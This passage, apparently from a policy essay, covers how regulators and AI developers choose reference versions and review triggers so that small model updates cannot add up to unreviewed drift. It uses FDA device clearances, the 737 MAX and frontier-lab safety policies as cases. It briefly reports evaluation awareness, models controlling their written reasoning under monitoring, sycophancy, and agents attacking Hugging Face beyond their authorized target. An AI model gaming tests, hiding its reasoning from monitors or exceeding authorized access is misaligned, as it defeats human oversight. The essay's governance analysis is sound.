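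One of the two, OsteoDetect, detects bone fractures. The FDA accepted it as the predicate for Transpara, which detects breast lesions on mammograms. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast products. Another fracture detector became the predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung, and a product that detects breast lesions on ultrasound became the predicate for one that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound.

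None of this shows that the breast detectors work badly. Youssef and colleagues compared the products' intended uses, not their performance, and they accept that the clearances may have met the FDA's definition of equivalence. A new product can also come with its own test results. But the fracture detector's record is no evidence about breast cancer, so those results must provide all the evidence that a breast detector works.

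Other studies suggest that such mismatches are a minority but not rare. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from a non-AI device in the first generation, and that the AI's task often changed along the chains of radiology devices. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes mostly small differences between intensive care devices and their predicates, but three products had predicates meant for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

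The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is weak reassurance because a slow decline is unlikely to lead to a recall. The FDA's adverse event database records individual incidents, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that gradual deterioration does not count as an incident.

New devices in these chains also follow their predicates quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. Only 14 of 141 predicates were used for more than one device that year, so that year's devices rarely had a common reference for comparison.

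Developers also give general-purpose AI models new uses, often within a single product. When a developer gives a chatbot control of a web browser, a reviewer can learn little from the old version's record of harmless conversation about what the new version will do with the browser. The reviewer can still use the old version as the reference for conversation, but needs an absolute limit and a fresh assessment for browsing.

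### The FDA's rule for a maker's own changes

The FDA applies a stricter comparison when a company modifies a device it already sells. The company has to submit a new 510(k) if the modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it majorly changes the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to decide.

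The maker of a medical device has to compare each modified version with the device described in its most recently cleared 510(k), not with the last modified version. It may make several changes without a new submission, but it should submit once their cumulative effect crosses the threshold for requiring one. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and then all of them together.

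In the earlier example of 12 updates, a maker following this rule would see a rise of 2 points instead of half a point at the fourth update. Assessing changes together also deals with the problem in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, where several changes each looked beneficial on their own.

A companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), applies the same rule to software and warns that a change such as an operating system upgrade may unexpectedly affect other code in the device. If makers cannot estimate how likely a software fault is to cause harm, it advises them to judge the risk by severity alone. That would suit many AI failures, because a clean record is weak evidence of how likely they are.

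The rule has gaps. The maker decides whether a change is significant, and the FDA acknowledges that companies and its own staff sometimes interpret that word differently. Both documents are guidance, not law. The reference version also moves forward with every clearance, so changes can still accumulate across clearances. The FDA partly addresses this by asking makers to include certain earlier, unsubmitted changes in the next application. The reviewer then learns what has changed since the last clearance, but not how much the device has changed since the first.

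### Changes approved in advance

Frequent retraining makes repeated submissions impractical, so the FDA now accepts predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and how they should affect safety and effectiveness. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new submission. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* dates the FDA's formal guidance on these plans to December 2024, and Afdideh and colleagues use a version from August 2025.

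Setting the limits in a plan before anyone knows which update will exceed them removes the temptation to loosen them for that update, but the choice of reference still matters. If a plan allows each retrained model to be half a point worse than the last, the developer could follow it exactly and still reproduce the 12-update example. If the plan instead allows half a point below the version that the FDA authorized, the total allowed decline stays at half a point however often the developer retrains.

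Under US law, a maker that cites a device with a predetermined change control plan as its predicate must use the version the FDA cleared or approved, without the later changes made under the plan. Those changes therefore cannot become the starting point for another device.

Few makers have used these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. Under a related provision of the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider defined in advance does not trigger a new assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed the definition has to be, and a vague one could allow a lot of drift without a new assessment.

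### The 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also approve new products as changes to old ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX by amending that certificate. The maker of such a derivative generally has to meet current requirements for whatever it changes significantly and for the areas the change affects. It can keep to older requirements elsewhere, and it can ask for an exception where meeting a current requirement would be impractical. The FAA granted Boeing such an exception for part of the system that alerts the crew to faults.

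The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep, fast manoeuvres, they made the aircraft handle differently from what the rules required. To address this, Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The early version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when the aircraft registered both a strong g-force and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

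In 2016, during development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the software, which could activate again after the pilots countered it. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

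In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported on the certification. It found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function, and that fragmented paperwork made it hard to judge whether the design complied with the rules. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking thoroughly enough that they still applied.

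The panel recommended that regulators assess every change from the top down, treating the aircraft, its pilots and its maintenance crew as one system. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support current safety standards and the maker must change it or apply for a new certificate.

The expansion of MCAS was a large change within the development of one aircraft, so the MAX is an imperfect example of slow drift. Anyone with both sets of figures would easily have seen the change by comparing the expanded version with the 0.6-degree version. But no choice of reference version helps a reviewer who is not given the facts. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about the expansion. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors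 charged.

The case is better evidence about what to compare. A reviewer of an AI update who looks only at the model could miss the equivalent of the lost g-force condition, such as a new permission to send email combined with the removal of a human check. Like an old certificate, a reference version can preserve the standards of its time as well as its performance, so a reviewer who uses the original version should still apply today's limits.

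### The cost of starting again

Manufacturers can fairly reply that full re-approval is expensive and may keep a safer product off the market. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer that changes its own device to reduce a known risk will probably need a new 510(k), and it cannot legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices that used 510(k) in 2024. Patients could spend five months with a fault that the manufacturer already knew how to fix, although that figure covers new products as well as modifications, and a simple fix may take less time.

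Getting a device authorized takes longer without a predicate. Devices that went through De Novo, the FDA's route for novel products of low or moderate risk, took a median of 372 days. They probably take longer partly because they are harder to assess, but a company facing a year's delay may still choose to keep an old design. Aircraft manufacturers have the same incentive, because a new certificate would cost far more than an amended one.

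The value of a full review also depends on the evidence it requires. Rita Redberg, the hip study's senior author, said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial. She wanted both premarket approval and a randomized trial for high-risk devices.

The reply is persuasive against requiring a full review of every update, but much weaker against comparing every update with an older reference, which may need only one more run of the same tests. The FDA already makes a similar distinction for some software changes. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores a device to its cleared specification, usually needs no new submission, but the maker still has to check for side effects.

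A reviewer can provisionally approve an urgent fix without changing the reference version. AEGIS handles one of its references this way. It records the performance of the last fully approved model, and a conditional approval does not change that record, even if the conditionally approved model is in use. Users get the fix, and the next update still has to meet the standard of a version that passed every check.

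### Rules for re-baselining

Every reference, whether a version or a limit, eventually stops being useful, so reviewers need rules for replacing it. Without such rules, a series of individually reasonable replacements can turn a fixed-reference review into a comparison with the previous version.

The team that wants an update released should not be able to change the reference version. Under the FDA's rule, a maker can decide that a change is too small to submit, but it must still compare the next change with the last version the FDA cleared. An AI developer can copy this by having someone who is not responsible for the release date decide when to change the reference, and by recording who decided and why. Ordinary approval of an update should never change the reference automatically.

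The proposed reference should first pass a full review under current limits. The reviewer should then run the old and new references on the same tests and record the difference. In the sequence of eight versions, a reviewer moving the reference from version 1 to version 6 would record that version 6 is 0.4 points worse than the original and 1.2 points worse than the best version. If the developer allows a total drift of 1 point from the original, 0.6 points remain. A developer who doesn't record the difference resets this allowance every time the reference moves.

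The reason for changing the reference should be a problem with the reference itself. For example, the old version may be unable to do the tasks people now use the model for, or a measure may have turned out to be misleading. The new version's failure is not a good reason. If an update has already failed, the reviewer should judge it by the old reference and treat any decision to release it anyway as an exception. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer learned something about the reference or just wanted a different result.

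Reviewers can tighten a reference on less evidence than they would need to loosen it, as long as they don't rely on one lucky score. They should also avoid changing the reference version and the absolute limit in the same decision, because that would leave no fixed standard for judging the change.

The developer should keep the old reference after replacing it, as a working model with its original instructions, tools and settings. Stored scores cover only what the developer measured at the time. If OpenAI kept the original GPT-4o, for example, it can still test that model for sycophancy, which its release tests did not cover. A working copy also lets the developer return to the old reference if replacing it proves to be a mistake.

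The record should show which reference each approval relied on. Under 510(k), a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it. An AI developer that withdraws a version over a safety fault should stop using it as a reference and reopen every approval that depended on a comparison with it.

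## Deciding when small updates require a full review

A full review takes much longer than rerunning existing tests, so a developer that frequently updates its model cannot fully review every version. It needs a trigger, a condition that makes a full review mandatory.

If only the size of a single update can trigger a full review, developers can make a large change through many small updates without ever triggering one. This can happen without anyone planning it, because engineers already have good reasons to prefer small updates, and avoiding a two-month review is another. The FDA largely prevents this for medical devices by having manufacturers add up their changes since the last clearance. The rules for AI are less consistent, and some don't specify which earlier version a developer should compare against.

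### Five kinds of trigger

The size of a single update is the easiest trigger for a full review to apply, because a developer can often estimate it in advance, for example from the amount of extra training. But this trigger misses a series of small updates, and size can be a poor measure of how much even one update changes a model's behavior. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update probably took far less computing power than the model's original training, yet it noticeably changed how the model treated its users.

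For a series of small updates, the total change since the last full review is a better trigger for a new one than the size of each update. The developer compares every update with the last fully reviewed version, separately for each measure. It may also want to count the updates, because ten rounds of retraining can change a model in ways that its scores do not show.

A time trigger requires a full review after, say, six months, however much or little the model has changed. It needs no measurement and leaves little room to argue about whether a change was significant. The review may also find problems that routine tests don't cover, or new ways people use and attack the model. But a model could receive one update or 50 in those six months. A tight deadline can also make reviews worse, which is why Anthropic doubled its interval from three months to six.

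Under a behaviour trigger, the developer runs a quick set of tests on every update and starts a full review if any result crosses a fixed limit. This trigger comes closest to measuring what reviewers care about, but it works only for behaviour the tests cover. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a behaviour trigger would probably have missed the GPT-4o update too.

The last kind of trigger is a change of use or permissions. The developer does a full review when the system gets new kinds of users, new tools or more authority, even if the model hasn't changed. Permissions can grow in small steps. A model might first read a user's email, then draft replies, then send them once the user agrees, and finally send them on its own. A reviewer should therefore compare all of the system's current permissions with those it had at the last full review.

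Because these triggers miss different things, a developer can use several and do a full review as soon as any one of them applies.

### Ten small updates

Suppose a developer fully reviews a model on 1 January, when its violation rate is 2.0 percent, and then releases an update on the first of each month. The single-update trigger is a rise of 0.5 percentage points, the cumulative trigger is a rise of 1 point since the last full review, and the time trigger is six months. The table shows the results of using the cumulative and time triggers separately, assuming that the developer knows the true rates and that every full review ends in approval.

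| Update | Violation rate | Change from previous version | Cumulative trigger: change since last full review | Time trigger: months since last full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 2.3% | +0.3 | +0.3 | 1 |
| 2, March | 2.5% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 2 |
| 3, April | 2.9% | +0.4 | +0.9 | 3 |
| 4, May | 2.8% | −0.1 | +0.8 | 4 |
| 5, June | 3.2% | +0.4 | +1.2: full review | 5 |
| 6, July | 3.5% | +0.3 | +0.3 | 6: full review |
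| 7, August | 3.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 8, September | 4.1% | +0.4 | +0.9 | 2 |
| 9, October | 4.2% | +0.1 | +1.0: full review | 3 |
| 10, November | 4.6% | +0.4 | +0.4 | 4 |

The single-update trigger never applies, although the violation rate more than doubles. The cumulative trigger leads to full reviews in June and October. The time trigger leads to one in July, after the rate has risen by 1.5 points.

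If the developer had released the same ten updates weekly, the cumulative trigger would still have required reviews at the fifth and ninth updates, but the time trigger would not have applied. If the violation rate had stayed at 2.0 percent all year, only the time trigger would have led to a review, which might have found a problem that the violation rate doesn't measure.

Neither trigger stops the decline. Under the cumulative trigger, each approved version becomes the new reference point, so the model can still reach 4.6 percent despite two full reviews. In October, reviewers should therefore report the rise of 2.2 points since January as well as the rise of 1 point since June, and apply an absolute limit.

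Sampling error makes the cumulative trigger less reliable than it looks in the table. With 1,000 fresh prompts per version, a reviewer comparing the June update with the January model would measure a rise of 1 point or more only a little over 60 percent of the time. If the model had not changed, the reviewer would still measure such a rise about 6 percent of the time. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of catching a 1-point rise should set the trigger below 1 point and use more prompts to limit false alarms.

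### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to have a cumulative trigger for a full review, which the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both multiplies effective compute by nine. Under version 2.2 of the policy (2025), the last to use this trigger, Anthropic measured these changes from its most recent comprehensive assessment.

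A chain of small updates could not avoid that trigger for long. Ten updates that each added 15 percent to effective compute would multiply it by slightly more than four, and the word "accumulated" meant that smaller improvements made after the main training also added up. The weakness was that the trigger tracked what went into the model, so if the model's behaviour got worse without much extra computing power, the company could wait up to six months before a comprehensive assessment.

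The policy in force since July 2026, version 3.4, relies mainly on a schedule. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a chosen date. That date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after it could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report. A model released and withdrawn between two such dates might never appear in one.

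Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than certain earlier models. In version 3.0, from February 2026, these were "the models covered in the most recent Risk Report". In version 3.4, they are "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks", including in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Neither version gives a numerical threshold for "significantly".

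Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, C and D, each slightly more capable than the last. Under version 3.0, the company would compare D with A. Under version 3.4, it can compare D with C if C's system card analysed the relevant risks. The point of comparison can now move with each analysis, as NASA's experience base moved with each flight.

Version 3.4 offers some protection because a model cannot become the reference without a published analysis, but the protection depends on how thorough that analysis is. If the main argument for C's safety in its system card were that C was close to B, the chain could continue until the next Risk Report. Anthropic described the May 2026 revision as one that "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", and a reader would not learn from that description that the reference had moved.

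The trigger for public models also depends only on capability. An update that made a model less honest but no more capable would not require an analysis before the next Risk Report. For models used inside the company, the trigger is a significant increase in certain risks, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

The baseline for safeguards also moves, because each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. If the company loosened one safeguard slightly before each of four reports, readers would see four minor entries and would have to compare the fourth report with the first to see the total change.

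A separate rule in the policy requires Anthropic to arrange a review by an outside organization when a Risk Report leaves out important information and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is whether AI progress has doubled compared with a largely fixed reference, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The review requirement applies to individual models, but the November declaration that Zinner quotes did not concern any single model, so it is unclear whether the declaration makes an outside review compulsory.

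Outside reviews can also arrive late. METR published its review of the August Risk Report on 5 November, almost four months after the date on which it assessed the models. That was four days before the date on the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. A review this slow can still correct the developer's reasoning, but it cannot check each update.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced two further measures, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The waiting period is triggered by how a model will be used, regardless of how much the model has changed. Its effect will depend on whether a lightly retrained model counts as newly trained. The pause raises a similar question, because a developer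 could stop releasing new models but keep updating old ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for a few kinds of severe risk. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless the risks are already covered by an existing Safeguards Report, which describes the protections for that level of risk. The thresholds stay fixed when OpenAI approves an update, so a series of small updates should eventually lead to a review as the model approaches a threshold. But a model just above High could move much closer to Critical under the same Safeguards Report.

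The framework's examples of deployments that need assessment include a change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as a significant new feature, that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". This test is cumulative because it compares the deployment with the report, so ten small features could make the report out of date just as one large feature could. Another example is an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. A reviewer who applied those words to one update at a time could pass a long series of small increases that add up to a large one. An increase that OpenAI had expected would also not count under this example, however large it was.

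The framework also covers only severe risks, so a gradual rise in sycophancy would not trigger a review under it. OpenAI may change these clauses in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review trigger based on access. A model starts at the research stage, in isolated test environments. It needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before its public release. This works well for large increases in access but less well for updates to a model that the public already uses, because those updates need not enter a new stage. OpenAI could close this gap by making every updated version start again at the research stage.

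Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, began with numerical thresholds. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model. The September 2025 version relies more on judgment. The company assesses risk when it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The framework does not clearly specify which earlier version the company should use for that comparison. A reviewer could therefore follow it by comparing each version with the previous one, and a series of small updates might not trigger another assessment until the next new model.

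### The European Union's rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developer of a highly capable model sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

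These words favour a cumulative reading, because the developer has to compare the current model with the case it made in its last report. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and new uses can all count as material changes. If a deliberate change requires an updated report, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it. But the developer decides what is material, and the code does not require it to keep a running total of changes. Each updated report also becomes the new baseline for comparison.

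The code also sets a six-month trigger for a developer's most capable models. The developer can skip an update if, among other reasons, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". To qualify as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of relevant capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase that risk.

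A safe reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment itself, or have been on the market before the code came out. This prevents the simplest kind of chain, where a developer skips the assessment for each model because it skipped it for the last one. But a similarly safe model can also skip evaluation by outside experts, and if it completes the rest of the process, it can apparently become the reference for the next model. The negligible margins could then add up over a series of models that no outsider had tested.

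Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". This means a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

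Two parts of this definition help catch small changes that add up. Compliance is judged against the requirements themselves, so a system that drifts below them fails however gradually it got there. The intended purpose is the one in the original assessment, so a provider cannot compare each new use only with the previous one. The definition's weakness is the word "planned", because a vague plan for a system that keeps learning after release could cover a long series of changes.

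### Systems that change without a version number

These rules work only if somebody can tell when a system has changed. A version number usually refers to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but an AI product can behave differently while its weights stay the same. Its developer may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, as OpenAI did when it first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A product may also remember earlier conversations, so two people using the same version get different behaviour. If it searches the web or uses another company's software, the results can change without notice.

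Continual training changes a model's weights, perhaps every day. Reviewers who wait for a new version will then have nothing to review, but treating each day's weights as a new version would give them far too much work.

Reviewers can use a dated snapshot in place of a version. The snapshot is a copy of the whole system as it was on a particular day, which they can run again later. It should contain the weights, system prompt, tools, permissions, safety filters, settings and any documents the model searches. If the developer cannot copy an outside tool, the snapshot can include recorded responses from it or a test substitute.

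Memory needs different treatment, because a developer should not keep its users' private conversations just to test the model. The developer can invent a few users instead. If every snapshot gets the same invented memories, differences between snapshots come from the rest of the system. To see what memory does, the developer can simulate several months of conversation and run the same tests before and after. This comparison might show that the model becomes more flattering the longer someone uses it, even though new users see the same behaviour as before.

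The developer can then fully review one snapshot, use it as the reference, and take new snapshots on a fixed schedule, such as every month. It should also take a snapshot whenever it adds a tool or permission. The same triggers apply as for numbered versions. If ten monthly snapshots had the same violation rates as the versions in the earlier example, the cumulative trigger would lead to full reviews in June and October.

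This check misses changes that appear and disappear between two snapshots, so a system that changes quickly needs more frequent snapshots. Some snapshot dates should be unannounced, because a team that knows the schedule can hold back a risky change until the day after. A snapshot is also less reliable if its copy of the outside world is inaccurate. OpenAI ran into this limit when it replayed past cases from its long-running model.

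The reviewer should write the snapshot's date on the approval, and the approval should cover only the system as it was on that date. Otherwise a developer could keep changing a product sold under one name and cite a review of a version its customers no longer use.

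## Keeping evaluations comparable when the tests change

A dated snapshot records which system the reviewers tested, but developers also keep revising their evaluation suites, meaning the tests, scoring rules and graders they use to judge a model. If scores from before and after a revision differ, the cause may be the model, the suite or both.

Suppose a model's violation rate has risen from 2 to 5 percent over six updates. The developer then retires some old prompts, writes new ones and switches to a newer grader, and the same model scores 2.4 percent on the revised suite. If the developer uses 2.4 percent as the new baseline, the 3-point rise disappears from the record. This can happen even if each change improved the suite and nobody meant to hide the rise.

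### Why developers have to change their tests

A test is saturated when recent models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

Saturation matters less for safety tests than for capability tests. Once every model scores 99 percent, a capability test cannot show further progress, but a safety test can still show a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. Its newer tests of the same danger may well catch any decline. But saturated tests take little effort to keep running, and a developer that drops them can no longer compare new versions with a long record of earlier results.

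Test items can also leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, which on a safety test can make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have already seen these flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version and Sol 5.5 percent. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop does not measure how much had leaked.

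Some tests have faulty questions or answer keys from the start, and others are created only after something goes wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. No earlier score existed for this behaviour, but OpenAI also ran the test on the older model, so readers could compare the two.

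Finally, models can behave better when they recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. If a model broke its specification on 5 percent of the prompts it took to be real and on none that it recognized as tests, that increase would lower its measured violation rate from 4.9 to 4.0 percent, even though it treated users the same way. The developer would then need more realistic tests, and scores from those tests are hard to compare with the old ones.

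### Three benchmarks that changed

The best-documented recent cases involve capability tests, where changing the test suite can exaggerate or hide progress. Such changes would distort safety scores in the same ways.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228, and moved to different testing software. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model was the same.

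METR separated the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the software alone lowered its result by about 7 percent. The new tasks then raised it by about 19 percent. Few people would have noticed the software's effect if METR had changed both at once. All these estimates are very uncertain, and most of the new ones fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

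The revision also changed the apparent rate of progress. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR attributed the difference to slightly different tasks. For the trend since 2019, it combined new results for recent models with old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions it did retest fell by 35 and 57 percent, so those of the three older models might have fallen too. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps results from the two suites as separate labelled series so that readers can avoid mixing them.

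In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it estimates time horizons. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and an unnecessary term in the calculation had made every curve too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the progress between models, even though it was the same for all of them. METR could correct the old figures by recalculating them from stored results, without running any model again.

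Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a more basic problem in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch eventually corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 percent in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch tested a selection of notable models on the corrected set and kept the old edition online.

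The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how Epoch handled smaller faults. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been wrong about one problem, so it regraded the models' stored answers. A second problem was itself faulty, which meant the models had answered the wrong question, so Epoch reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10 percent. Evaluators can therefore use stored answers to correct old scores when the grader changes, but they need to run the old model again when the prompt changes.

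The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. Its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), explained that it had delayed updates to keep the index stable through several model launches, then decided that the field was moving too fast to wait. It released two new editions in quick succession in September. Together, they dropped a saturated science test, corrected answer keys, changed some grading and added harder tasks. The table compares scores that OpenAI published for an older edition with those that Artificial Analysis published for the second new edition.

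| Model | Older edition (v4.1.1) | Newer edition (v4.3) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | About −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | About −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | About −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | About −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | About −14 |

Comparing Sol's score of 61 on the older edition with Astra's 53 on the newer one would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's newer model was 8 points worse. The two were almost level on the older edition, and an early analysis excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described their performance as similar. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) had Astra leading by 6 points on the newer edition. Both statements were accurate for their edition. The company's model page for Astra has also shown a third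 score, 57, so a score is hard to interpret without its edition number.

### Changed safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's system card for Astra warns readers not to compare its safety test results directly with scores from earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time. Instead, the card reports results for older models beside Astra's. This is the right basic method because all the models are then scored on the same test.

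OpenAI notes that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. If an update after launch had made Sol slightly worse, Astra would look better by comparison, and the card would not show Sol's decline. Comparing Astra with a dated snapshot of Sol as first released would prevent this.

The source of the prompts can also bias a comparison, though less obviously. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat past GPT models. It acknowledges that older models are expected to score lower on those attacks. Such prompts help show whether OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses, but they favour the new model.

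Suppose two models each break the specification on 4 percent of ordinary prompts, but on different ones. On a suite made only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail almost every time and the new one perhaps 4 percent of the time, although neither is safer. A developer that rebuilt its suite from the previous model's failures for every release could report an improvement each time while the overall violation rate stayed the same or rose. The developer can avoid this by adding a random sample of ordinary prompts, or by collecting failures from both models.

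OpenAI kept one older test from the launch of ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It uses requests that combine text and images. Astra mostly did better than Sol on this test, but Astra did worse on hateful content, by an amount that OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. This is another case of the "no detected harm" rule, so a reviewer would need to know how large a decline the test could have detected.

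OpenAI updated the card on 22 September 2026 to add results for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had revised some of its alignment tests by then, so it also published Astra's results on the revised versions. Readers can compare Astra's scores on the old and new versions to see how much the revision itself changed them.

On 9 September OpenAI rewrote the card's section on models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored, to stress that the measurement counts only what a model writes in its reasoning. It also removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion. The clarification matters because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does. A future model could write less about being tested while recognizing tests just as often.

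Scores can be hard to compare even when the scoring rule stays the same. In some tests of dangerous capability, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, so that a model cannot seem less capable by declining to help. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, argues that a few of Astra's large gains are probably artefacts of this rule. If Astra refuses more often than Sol, its score rises even if its ability has not improved.

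### Linking two suites

When a test suite has changed, a reviewer can estimate what the new model would have scored on the old suite. This is called linking, and exam boards use similar methods to compare students who sat different editions of a test. Linking requires at least one model that has been run on both suites.

Linking works better on log-odds than on percentages. The log-odds of a violation rate *p* are

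$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the old model has a violation rate of 4 percent on suite A and 9 percent on suite B. The new model, tested only on suite B, has a violation rate of 10 percent.

1. Convert the old model's two rates to log-odds, which gives −3.178 on A and −2.314 on B.
2. Subtract the first from the second. The shift from A to B is 0.864.
3. Convert the new model's rate on B, which gives −2.197, and subtract the shift. The result is −3.061.
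4. Convert −3.061 back to a percentage, which gives about 4.5 percent.

The new model's 10 percent on suite B therefore corresponds to about 4.5 percent on suite A, slightly worse than the old model's 4 percent. Subtracting percentage points would have given 5 percent, which is close, but the same method would give a new model that scored 3 percent on B an impossible −2 percent on A. Using log-odds gives 1.3 percent.

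An easier suite can hide a decline. If the old model had scored 4 percent on suite A and 2 percent on suite B, a new model that scored 3 percent on suite B would seem to have improved on the old 4 percent. Linked back to suite A, however, its rate would be about 5.9 percent.

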